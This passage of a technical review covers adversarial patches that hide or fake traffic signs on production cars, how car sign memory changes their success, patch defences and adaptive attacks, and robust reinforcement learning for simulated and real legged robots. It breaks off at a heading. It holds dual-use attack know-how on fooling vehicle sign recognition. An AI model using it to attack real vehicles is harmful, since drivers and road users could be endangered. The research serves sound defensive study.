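Three runs are too few to rule out an attack, since one that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues think more runs would change little because no combination gave a mixed result. Their estimate that the findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023 is harder to accept. It counts every vehicle the five brands sold, although they tested only one model from each of four of them, at low speed and in good light.

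### Signs that the car remembers

While looking for an explanation, the researchers found that three of the four cars have what they call spatial memorization. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, however long that takes.

To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited between 20 and 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still kept the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while C1 no longer had it after 20. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after last detecting it.

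The car needs this memory because it detects a speed limit sign before reaching it, and the new limit applies only from the sign onwards. Because a single detection is enough for the car to store a sign, a false sign has to fool the car only once, but a patch meant to hide a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it.

Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks, however. C1 has no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, so those patches probably had little effect on its detector. C2 has such memory and was the only car fooled, so the two successful patches must have kept the STOP sign hidden during the whole approach. Wang and colleagues present memory as only one possible major factor.

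### From single frames to a whole approach

Few research groups can borrow a fleet of cars, so the paper offers a way to estimate the effect of memory from tests on ordinary detectors. It divides the distance *d* over which the car can normally see the sign into *n* equal segments and measures *f*ᵢ, the share of frames in segment *i* in which the attack works. The car drives at speed *v* and needs at least time *t* to memorise a sign. It therefore has *d* ÷ *vt* separate chances to do so, or *d* ÷ *nvt* in each segment. The estimated success rates for a whole approach are:

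hiding: SysHA = product over all segments of *f*ᵢ^(*d* ÷ *nvt*)

appearing: SysAA = 1 − product over all segments of (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d* ÷ *nvt*)

The first formula gives the probability that hiding a sign works every time, and the second gives the probability that a false sign works at least once. If the per-frame success rates are equal, the second probability is at least as high as the first, because an attack that succeeds every time also succeeds at least once.

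As a simplified example, suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A patch that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds only if it works all 20 times, which happens in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of passes. A false sign that the car detects only 10% of the time at each chance needs just one detection, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of passes.

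Treating the 20 moments as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring frames look alike and a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, the rates would return to 90% and 10%. Huang and colleagues designed their patches to cause long unbroken runs of missed detections, although they targeted pedestrian detectors.

Both success rates also depend on the number of moments. With five instead of 20, the hiding attack would succeed in 59% of passes and the false sign in 41%. A manufacturer could make this change by having the car wait four times as long before it memorises a sign, which would give more protection against false signs but less against hiding attacks.

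Wang and colleagues applied their hiding formula to outdoor measurements of printed STOP-sign patches, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second. The table shows these estimates beside the results from the cars.

| Attack | Frames hidden, model the patch was made for | Estimate for a whole approach | Frames hidden, six other models | Estimate for a whole approach | Combinations that worked on cars |
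|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

RP₂'s low estimate on its own model comes mainly from close range. It hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but this ranged from every frame between 25 and 30 metres to only 10% between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would have had plenty of chances to detect the sign.

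SIB also has a version that produces a false STOP sign. It worked in a smaller share of frames than the hiding version, but its estimated success over a whole approach was higher, at 87.6% versus 45.1% on the model it was designed on and 64.2% versus 12.4% on the others. Another false-sign attack had a refinement that raised its per-frame success by 22 percentage points. By the same calculation, that refinement added less than two points over a whole approach, because the attack already reached 98.2% without it.

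A third kind of attack makes the car read one sign as another, for example a 25 mph limit as a higher one. Its success would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory, and the study didn't test this.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested false signs on production cars. The attack uses an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign. It succeeded 97% of the time across two commercial systems and two types of sign. This fits the prediction that false signs are easier, but it doesn't prove that memory was the reason. The patterns were also much better than older patterns at fooling unfamiliar models, so they might have worked on cars without any memory.

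### Patches made for one detector and tried on another

An attacker who can't see a car's software needs a patch made for one detector to work on others. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested this with patches that hide people. They made a patch for each of eight detectors, seven YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN, and tried it on all eight. In every pairing, mAP fell below 45%, on a scale where each detector's own output on clean images counts as 100%. But because seven of the eight detectors are from the YOLO family, the experiment mostly tests transfer within that family.

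Zhu and colleagues designed a single patch using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on SSD, a detector they had not used in the design. SSD scored 32.08, 38% lower than with a plain white patch. By the same comparison, Faster R-CNN's score fell 36% and YOLOv5's fell 56%, so the patch was at least as effective against SSD as against one of the detectors used to design it.

Patches sometimes transfer even between models built for different tasks. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied patches made for image classifiers to object detectors. The patches alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score only slightly, from 36.88 to 33.62 mAP. Adding noise to the image as well lowered it to 20.89, but noise lowers a detector's score even without a patch, so the patch accounts for only part of that drop.

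Unlike transfer tests, some tests let the attacker adapt the patch to each target. MohajerAnsari and colleagues repeatedly queried each detector and adjusted the patch according to its confidence scores. They suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with the transformer-based YOLOS. Which design is more robust depends on the attack. Faster R-CNN was the easiest target here, but in Yan and colleagues' comparison it kept a higher score than any YOLO version when each faced a patch made for it.

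These experiments make it plausible that a patch will affect a detector its designer has never seen, but they don't measure how often this would happen in cars. Most of the figures come from patches pasted into stored photographs of people and everyday objects, and the detectors were public.

### Defences, and attackers who know them

Most defences try to find and remove the patch before the detector processes the image. To compare defences, Zheng and colleagues created 94 types of patch with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They added the patches to photographs of people to make a set of 94,000 images, whereas earlier sets had at most about 9,300. They tested nine defences of this kind and two that come with a mathematical guarantee.

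Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.74%. The table shows the average with each defence, the worst single result, and the results of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the defence and designed the patch to get around it. The table omits one defence, an older patch detector with an average of 63.12%.

| Defence | What it relies on | Average | Worst result | Against an adaptive attack |
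|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Differences from normal images | 76.53% | 55.79% | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | A large segmentation model | 76.12% | 40.99% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | A trained patch detector | 75.94% | 46.93% | Vulnerable |
| LGS | Abrupt pixel changes | 71.58% | 29.55% | Vulnerable |
| SAC | A trained segmentation model | 60.88% | 20.62% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Unusually complex image areas | 58.85% | 18.96% | Relatively robust |
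| Zmask | Unusually strong features | 56.71% | 6.43% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | An image generator with random steps | 56.23% | 11.98% | Relatively robust |

None of these defences combines good protection, resistance to adaptive attacks and a usable speed. NutNet is fast and has the best scores, but an attacker who knows the defence can weaken it. PAD resists such attacks far better but needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. It also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, and it fell behind many other defences in the physical tests.

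Jedi and Zmask resist adaptive attacks because they detect properties that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. PAD and DIFFender resist because their complexity or randomness makes it hard to search for a patch that gets past them. Their resistance is less reassuring, since a better search might succeed.

A defense can locate a patch accurately and still fail to restore detection of the person behind it. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was better at stopping attacks, despite only average accuracy in locating patches.

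Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to remove. Most defences raised average precision by only a few points against two such kinds. These patches also did less damage to undefended detectors, which still reached 71% to 73%. Retraining three defences on the new images improved them by 15.09 points on average, but the benefit against unfamiliar patches varied by defence. On one kind that was not in the training images, SAC rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, while the older patch detector rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

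A newer method, in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), kept average precision at 89.62% or higher against several natural-looking patches. It combines analysis of the image at different levels of detail with retraining on attacked images. Retraining can also prompt attackers to produce stronger patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between attacking a detector and retraining it, then tested the resulting patches on 21 YOLO detectors that had not been retrained this way. In one of its two set-ups, patches from the second round did clearly more damage than those from the first, although patches from later rounds transferred less well.

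The two defences with a guarantee, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, rule out adaptive attacks as long as the number and size of the patches stay within set limits. In a test with one patch and YOLOv3, DetectorGuard reached 68.50% and ObjectSeeker 69.16%, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87.42%.

None of these scores accounts for a car's memory. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding has to reveal the sign only once, whereas a defence against false signs must block them every time. In the simplified example with 20 independent moments, a defence with a 20% chance of revealing a hidden sign at each moment would reveal it at least once in about 99% of passes. A defence with a 95% chance of blocking a false sign at each moment would keep it out of memory in only 36% of passes.

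### What a success rate on a model means for a vehicle

A high model-level success rate is good evidence that a particular detector has a weakness under the test conditions, which matters directly to a manufacturer that uses the same detector. For any other car, the rate doesn't show whether the patch transfers, whether it works throughout the approach, or whether the car remembers signs. A patch that works in every frame during half of the approach and in none during the other half has an average success rate of 50%. On a car that remembers signs, such a patch would always fail to hide a real sign but always succeed in creating a false one. A paper that reports success separately for each distance at least lets readers see where in the approach the patch works.

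A low average attack success rate across cars does not prove safety either. The average was 6.67%, but the attack succeeded in all three runs on C2, and that is the relevant result for C2's owner.

Even when a car misreads a sign, it does not necessarily drive incorrectly. Wang and colleagues recorded what appeared on the display, and a driver who looks at the road can still see a STOP sign with stickers on it. The consequences are more serious if the vehicle acts on the reading without the driver. When Ma, Wang and colleagues fed their false signs to a simulated automated vehicle, it made an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

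## Simulated walking robots with altered observations, actions and physics

A walking robot's policy has to keep the robot upright as well as move it forward, which requires correcting its balance many times a second. Researchers usually use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a set of standard walking tasks, to study how such policies fail. Among the simulated robots, Hopper is a single leg that hops, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two legs, Ant has four, and Humanoid is built roughly like a person.

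At each step the policy receives joint angles and velocities and returns a torque, or turning force, for each joint. Hopper has 11 readings and three torques, while Humanoid has 376 readings. According to *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is forward progress minus a penalty for effort. Hopper and Humanoid also add a bonus for keeping a healthy posture. One step in Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, so a full episode of 1,000 steps covers eight seconds. In that time an expert policy collects a total reward of about 3,200, and a random policy collects roughly zero.

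### Where a perturbation enters

Suppose a robot's policy brakes whenever the measured distance to a wall is under 1.0 m. At a true distance of 0.95 m, the robot should brake, but a reading error of 0.1 m can raise the measurement to 1.05 m, and the robot keeps going.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe this case with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary ν replaces the true state *s* with a false reading ν(*s*), which must come from a set B(*s*) of permitted readings near *s*. The policy acts on the false reading, but the world responds from the true state:

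*a* ~ π(· | ν(*s*)), then *s′* ~ P(· | *s*, *a*)

For the robot at 0.95 m, B(*s*) runs from 0.85 to 1.05 m. The "adversary" can be an attacker or the sensor's worst possible error.

This small change to the standard model makes the best policy much harder to find. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without randomness. Zhang and colleagues gave a three-state example where that policy earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always make it choose the wrong action, while a policy that ignores its readings and acts at random still earns something. They also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state, since protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another.

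The robot may also read the distance correctly and decide to brake, but carry out a different command. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two models of altered actions. If *a* is the chosen action and *ã* is what the motors carry out, the models are:

*ã* = *a* with probability 1 − α, or an adversary's action *ā* with probability α

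*ã* = *a* + δ, where an adversary chooses the small change δ

With α = 0.1, the adversary could make the robot accelerate in one step out of ten on average. The model with δ represents a brake that is always a little too weak, or a sudden outside push that partly cancels the motor's force.

Finally, the reading and the command may both be right while the floor is wet. The robot brakes at 0.95 m but now needs 1.2 m to stop. The usual model for this is the robust Markov decision process, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trace to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with a whole set 𝒫 of possible ones and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

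maximum over policies π of ( minimum over P in 𝒫 of the expected total reward of π under P )

When only the physics is altered, the policy still sees the true state. The term "robust reinforcement learning" often refers only to this setting, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing it with robustness to false readings. For example, training a policy on wet floors does not teach it to handle faulty distance sensors.

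A delayed command is correct but arrives late, so delays don't fit neatly into any of the three models. Chen and colleagues therefore count them as a separate source of failure.

### A bound on the lost reward

For altered observations, Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an adversary can take away. Let V(*s*) be the total reward the policy expects from state *s* with true readings, and Ṽ(*s*) the total with the worst permitted readings. For every state:

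V(*s*) − Ṽ(*s*) ≤ *C* × (largest D between π(· | *s*) and π(· | *ŝ*), over all states *s* and permitted readings *ŝ*)

D is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When the only choice is whether to brake, it is the difference between the two probabilities of braking.

The braking policy has the worst possible value, D = 1, because it always brakes at 0.95 m and never brakes at a reading of 1.05 m. Another policy's probability of braking might rise steadily from 0 at 1.5 m to 1 at 0.5 m. The same reading error would then lower that probability from 55% to 45%, so D would be only 0.1.

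The constant *C* depends on the largest reward in a single step, R, and on the discount factor γ, which makes a reward *t* steps in the future count γᵗ times as much as one now:

*C* = 2R × [1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)²]

The large term, γ ÷ (1 − γ)², comes from errors that compound over time. Suppose false readings change the action with probability D at each step. After *t* steps, the chance that the robot has left its original course is at most *t* × D, and a robot that is off course can lose up to 2R at that step. Adding up *t* × D × 2R × γᵗ over all future steps gives 2R × D × γ ÷ (1 − γ)². If each error reduced reward only in the step where it occurred, the sum would grow with 1 ÷ (1 − γ) instead. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for walking tasks, 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is 100 and γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 9,900.

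The bound is too loose to predict the reward of an actual robot. At γ = 0.99, *C* is about 19,800 R, but the discounted total reward always lies between −100 R and +100 R, so no policy can lose more than 200 R. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01, and it gives no useful guarantee even for the gradual braking policy, which has D = 0.1. Designers can still use the bound to identify what to reduce during training, namely how much the policy's actions change when its readings change slightly.

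### Falls that the average reward hides

In Hopper, a fall ends the episode, but the robot keeps the reward it has already collected. Average reward can therefore drop slowly while falls become common. Suppose a perturbation gives the robot a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling at each step and has no other effect. Over 1,000 steps, 39% of episodes end in a fall, yet the robot completes 787 steps on average and keeps about 79% of its reward. A real robot that fell this often would be useless, because 1,000 steps is only eight seconds of walking.

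Chen and colleagues measured reward and falls separately on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They scored performance by the reward under five conditions beyond the training range, such as very low friction and links 50% heavier than normal. They also measured how often the robot stayed up for 20 seconds when its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest performance scores stayed up in only about a quarter of the delayed episodes. The two measures come from partly different conditions, but anyone choosing the policy with the best reward would still have chosen one that usually falls when commands are late.

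HalfCheetah is less suitable for this question because its reward has no term for posture. When a policy loses reward, the robot may have fallen over or may just be running more slowly.

### Random noise and searched noise, 2017 to 2020

The first attacks on RL policies altered the images in video games rather than the joint readings of robots. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that input changes too small for people to notice significantly reduced performance on every task and with every training algorithm they tried, whether or not they had full access to the policy. Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

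Zhang and colleagues later reported that an ordinary policy for the game Pong won every point on clean images, for a score of +21. When an attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, the policy lost every point, for a score of −21.

In the walking tasks, each normalised reading could be off by up to 0.075 in Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 in Walker2d. The policies were trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Random errors within these limits did little harm. Hopper's average reward fell from 3,168 to 2,915, Walker2d's fell by 3%, and Humanoid's rose slightly. Errors found by search cut Hopper's reward to 734.

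Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks. The maximal action difference attack looks for the permitted reading that changes the policy's action most, which is the quantity in their bound. The robust Sarsa attack learns from the policy's runs how much reward each action leads to, then looks for the reading that triggers the worst action. An older attack, which used the value estimates left over from training, reduced Hopper's reward only to 1,799, so a tester who used that attack alone would have thought the policy more than twice as robust as it was.

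Both new attacks assume that the attacker has the policy's parameters and can alter every reading at every step, which few real attackers could do. The simulation results are better understood as a measure of how bad an unlucky pattern of errors could be. Researchers have since used searches to make a real four-legged robot fall also.

### Smoother policies

Zhang and colleagues base their remedy directly on the bound. During training, they search around each visited state for the permitted reading that changes the action most, and penalize that change. This trains the policy to respond similarly to similar readings. The table shows the average reward of PPO policies trained with and without the penalty, each under the strongest of five attacks against it.

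| Task | Training | Clean reward | Reward under the strongest attack | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 | 23% |
| Hopper | With smoothness penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 | 40% |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 914 | 20% |
| Walker2d | With smoothness penalty | 4,912 | 2,468 | 50% |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 | 17% |
| Humanoid | With smoothness penalty | 6,624 | 6,074 | 92% |

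Clean reward went up in all three tasks, by 26% in Humanoid, although one would expect a smoother policy to lose some. The gradual braking policy, for example, sometimes brakes when the wall is still 1.4 m away and may not brake at 0.6 m. However, a version of the method that handles the search differently lowered Walker2d's clean reward by 3%, and with DDPG, another RL algorithm, the penalty lowered Hopper's by 5% to 7%.

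Each result in the table comes from a single policy, and RL results vary a lot between training runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the training at least 15 times per task, and most of the smoothed policies again performed better under attack. They chose the strength of the penalty from six values. They attacked the policies with errors of the same size as in training, so the table doesn't show what happens when the errors are larger than the designer expected.

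### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to attack the policy during training. The simplest version, which adds false readings during ordinary training, failed badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO at every training step, the resulting Hopper policy earned a reward of 6 without attacks and 3.6 under attack. The policy had never learned to hop, so its relative robustness of 59% means little.

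This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the PPO experiment used an attack that Zhang and colleagues describe as unsuitable for PPO. The attack lowers the value of the state the policy thinks it is in, rather than the value of the action it takes. However, a more suitable attack on DDPG also gave a poor result. In Hopper, the reward was 973 without an attack and 24 under attack.

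Pinto and colleagues proposed a more gradual method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in 2017. A second policy, the adversary, learns to push the robot with forces of limited strength, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two policies train in turns, so the adversary keeps adapting to the robot's current weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' version for Hopper, the adversary pushes the foot with at most 5 newtons. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pinto's team found that this training improved ordinary performance as well as robustness to changes in mass and friction. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tests with these changes, altering Hopper's torso mass and friction in the same way to avoid choosing changes that favour its own method.

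The same scheme also works for perturbing observations and actions. In ATLA, the method of the 2021 paper on learned adversaries, the second policy alters the robot's readings instead of pushing the robot. Tessler and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that alters the robot's actions, and report better performance even without perturbations. They suggest that the adversary keeps the policy from relying too much on the exact training conditions. In a contest between two robots, the opponent can act as the adversary, though it changes the robot's true situation rather than its readings.

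The main drawback of training with an adversary is that it takes longer. Chen and colleagues trained ATLA, which uses an adversary, for about 5 million steps, following its original settings, and ordinary PPO for 2 million.

### Planning for the worst physics

Robust value functions deal with altered physics without a second policy. A value function estimates the total reward that the robot can still expect from a state. The ordinary version averages over the next states that one model of the physics predicts. The robust version uses the least favourable model in the set 𝒫:

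V(*s*) = maximum over actions *a* of [ reward(*s*, *a*) + γ × minimum over P in 𝒫 of the average V(*s′*) ]

How much clean reward a robust policy gives up depends on how much the designer includes in the set 𝒫. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 on a dry floor and 20 on a wet one, while a slow gait earns 70 and 60. If 𝒫 includes wet floors, the robust policy walks slowly and earns 30 points less on dry floors than the fast gait would, even if it never encounters a wet one. If 𝒫 excludes wet floors, the policy walks fast and earns 40 points less on a wet floor than the slow gait would.

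Domain randomisation, a less pessimistic alternative, draws gravity, mass and other quantities at random for each training episode and maximises the average reward instead of the worst-case reward. The slow gait would still have the higher average if half the floors were wet, at 65 against 60, but the fast gait would average 92 against 69 if only one floor in ten were wet.

A designer can also filter the policy's readings without changing the policy itself. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of such defences and attacks on a lunar lander and a simulated motorway. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, while averaging recent readings consistently worked well. Averaging may suit a walking robot less well, because the average of the last three readings lags one time step behind the robot's current position, and even a short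 delay can upset its balance.

### Robust Gymnasium

Each of these methods came with its own tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one earlier benchmark was designed specifically for robust RL, and that it had six MuJoCo tasks and changed only the environment. *Robust Gymnasium* has more than 60 tasks, including the MuJoCo walkers, robot arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid, and teams of policies that each control part of one body.

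A tester can alter the readings, reward, actions or environment, separately or together. The changes can be random or adversarial. They can also be fixed changes to the robot, such as a torso length of 0.5 instead of 0.3, or outside disturbances such as wind. The tester also decides how often the changes occur and whether to introduce them during training or only afterwards.

Gu and colleagues tested ten algorithms and reported most results as curves rather than numbers. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on HalfCheetah with random noise added to the observations or the actions, at a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Performance dropped quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policy had not been trained with the noise. In Ant, noise every 50 steps reduced performance more than the same noise every 100 steps.

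OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing physics, lost much of its reward when gravity and wind varied in Ant and when the torso and foot changed length in Hopper. On two robot arm tasks where the appearance or position of objects changed in linked ways, the RSC algorithm was steadier than ATLA and one other method. Noise sometimes helped, as with PCRPO, an algorithm that also limits a safety cost, which did better in Walker2d when trained with noise than without it.

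In one test, Gu and colleagues used a large language model as the adversary, giving it a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and having it return a false state for the Ant policy. The PPO policy lost more reward than it did with random noise from the same range. They compared the language model only with noise, which even a simple search usually beats, so the result doesn't show that it is a strong adversary.

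The experiments show that each algorithm has weaknesses, but they can't show how much robust training helps. They tested the standard algorithms with noise in HalfCheetah and the robust ones with changed environments in other tasks, so they don't compare the two groups directly.

### Robust and standard algorithms on the same tests

RobustRLlib, which shares two authors with Robust Gymnasium, makes that comparison. Chen and colleagues ran 14 robust and six standard algorithms on 220 perturbations, with five training runs per algorithm. For the MuJoCo walkers, they multiplied gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest of four severity levels and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the strongest. They rescaled the scores on all tasks so that 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of a good reference policy.

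The robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest, and both groups got worse with each level. For domain randomisation, one of the robust algorithms, a likely reason is its narrow training range. The version used on the walkers varied the physics only between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, so the mildest level was at the edge of that range and the strongest was far outside it.

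Part of the robust methods' lead also comes from the standard algorithms they are built on. Robust methods that learn by interacting with the simulator scored about 9.5 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 5.5 to 6.6 points above their own base algorithms. ATLA's longer training may account for some of the remaining gain.

A method's intended use did not fully predict where it did best. Domain randomisation, which varies only the physics, was best against both changed physics and late commands. A version of ATLA with a smoothness penalty and a memory of recent readings was best against false readings, as intended, and also against altered actions, which were not part of its training.

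Because real robots rarely face one change at a time, Chen and colleagues combined several in Hopper: different friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy torques, and commands that arrived one or two steps late. They adapted these from the settings of OmniH2O, a system for controlling humanoid robots, so engineers already prepare for changes of this kind. Applied on their own, the changes in physics lowered the score most. The delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall rather than just slow down. With all the changes combined, the strongest algorithm that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from recorded data each scored less than half of what they did without them.

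## A four-legged robot brought down by small disturbances

The searches on MuJoCo robots gave the attacker so much control that it was unclear how well the results applied to physical robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich also searched for attacks, but only among disturbances that a working robot might plausibly meet. They tested this search on two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg, and destabilised the real robot with one of the attacks they found.

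### A blind controller and one that sees the ground

The simpler controller is a small, blind neural network. It receives 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's velocity, the positions and velocities of the 12 joints, and the joint targets from the previous step. It outputs new joint targets, which a conventional motor controller turns into torques. Shi and colleagues trained it from public code, without random pushes, as a minimal example.

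The other controller, which Takahiro Miki and colleagues published in 2022, was among the most robust available. It also receives 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground and a short history of joint movements, and its network has a memory. Team CERBERUS used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition to explore underground sites. According to Shi and colleagues, it rarely fails in the real world.

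### What domain randomization leaves out

Most walking controllers get their robustness from domain randomization, which randomly varies the simulated conditions during training. For example, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) varies the coefficient of static friction between 0.3 and 1.6, shifts the robot's centre of mass, and periodically changes its speed to simulate pushes.

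The method can work well, as it did in RobustRLlib's tests, but an engineer has to think of each condition and choose its range. *HuMBLE* (2026), which teaches humanoids to move like people, added random bumps to the simulated ground only after its first tests on a real Unitree G1 showed that the robot's ankles were too stiff. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with conditions outside the range, such as a load of 80% of the robot's own weight or an oily floor. Its two-legged robots adapt a learned model of the physics to the conditions they meet.

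A robot may withstand every single push within the range and still fall to a particular sequence of them. Shi and colleagues examined this problem, which a wider range would not solve. Suppose a fall requires one specific push direction out of four at each of 20 steps. There are 4²⁰, or about 10¹², possible sequences, so a million random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the one that makes the robot fall.

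Many similar sequences would also bring down a real robot, which raises the chance that random pushes would do so. But random pushes tend to cancel out. If each of 20 equal pushes goes left or right at random, the net effect is typically that of four or five pushes in one direction.

A tester who can see how the robot responds needs far fewer tries. If the right push at each step tilted the robot slightly more than the other three, the tester could find the sequence one step at a time, in at most 80 tries.

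### An adversary rewarded for falls

Automated searches for falls existed before the ANYmal study. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) looked for constant errors in the joint torques of two MuJoCo robots. For example, one motor might be 30% too strong for the whole run. They compared random search with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate errors and recombines the most damaging ones. Errors of 30% or more greatly reduced the reward of the four-legged Ant and tended to make it fall, but the two-legged Humanoid was unaffected even at 50%.

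Shi and colleagues instead trained a second policy, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. It receives the same information as the controller, including the robot's current posture, and can choose a new disturbance at every step. It can therefore wait until one foot is in the air before it pushes. The adversary's reward at each step is:

−1 while the robot has not failed + *a* × *g* + *b* × (ω₁² + ω₂²) + *c* × (total torque beyond the joints' limits)

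Here *g* rises from −1 when the robot stands upright to 1 when it is on its back, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. The torque term measures excess torque as a fraction of each joint's limit. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each of the three terms counts. These terms play the same role as watching the tilt in the 20-step example, because they reward the adversary for progress long before it causes a fall.

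One of the two restrictions that keep the disturbances realistic is a limit on their size. Against the perceptive controller, the adversary could change the commanded velocity by up to 0.5 m/s and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second, shift the robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3°, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons along each axis.

The other restriction was that the disturbance had to change smoothly. Without it, the adversary learned to jump back and forth between the largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors don't do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in the adversary's network, so that a small change in the robot's state could only cause a small change in the disturbance. Against the perceptive controller, they also limited the disturbance's change in each 0.02-second step to a tenth of its maximum, so a false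 tilt needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum of 3°.

When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, as most adversarial training does, it never made the robot fall. This approach is simpler because it doesn't require designing a separate reward by hand. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses it for simulated four-legged robots.

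The adversary learns to make the robot walk badly rather than fall because most of the controller's reward depends on how well the robot walks, and a fall ends the run with a reward of 0. If bad walking lowers the reward by 0.5 points per step, an adversary that keeps the robot stumbling for 200 steps takes away 100 points, while one that topples it after 10 steps takes away only 5.

Dropping the penalty for each step without a failure also prevented falls. The robot still fell when the terms for tilt and shaking, or the one for torque, were dropped, but training took 650 or 720 rounds instead of 240.

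### No falls in 1,000 push tests

Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard push tests on the blind controller in simulation. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, and the tests pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. One test applied a constant random force, another applied a new random force every two seconds, a third applied the maximum force in random directions, and the last applied a 0.2-second impact. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

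A force of 100 newtons is about a fifth of the robot's weight, so the individual pushes were not tiny. The adversary could also change its push at every step, far more often than the standard tests did, which may explain part of its advantage.

A contest with people partly controls for this. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks, using pushes of up to 100 newtons and changes to the sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained an adversary that could act only five times a second and received no joint readings. The robot survived for 1.38 seconds on average against this adversary, compared with 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds against the three successful volunteers.

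The blind controller had never trained with pushes, which might explain why it was so easy to topple. Shi and colleagues therefore trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller without this training, but a learned adversary limited to the same 100 newtons could still make the robot fall.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. A similar adversary toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot whose controller plans its movements from an explicit model of the physics.

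### Three degrees of false tilt on the real robot

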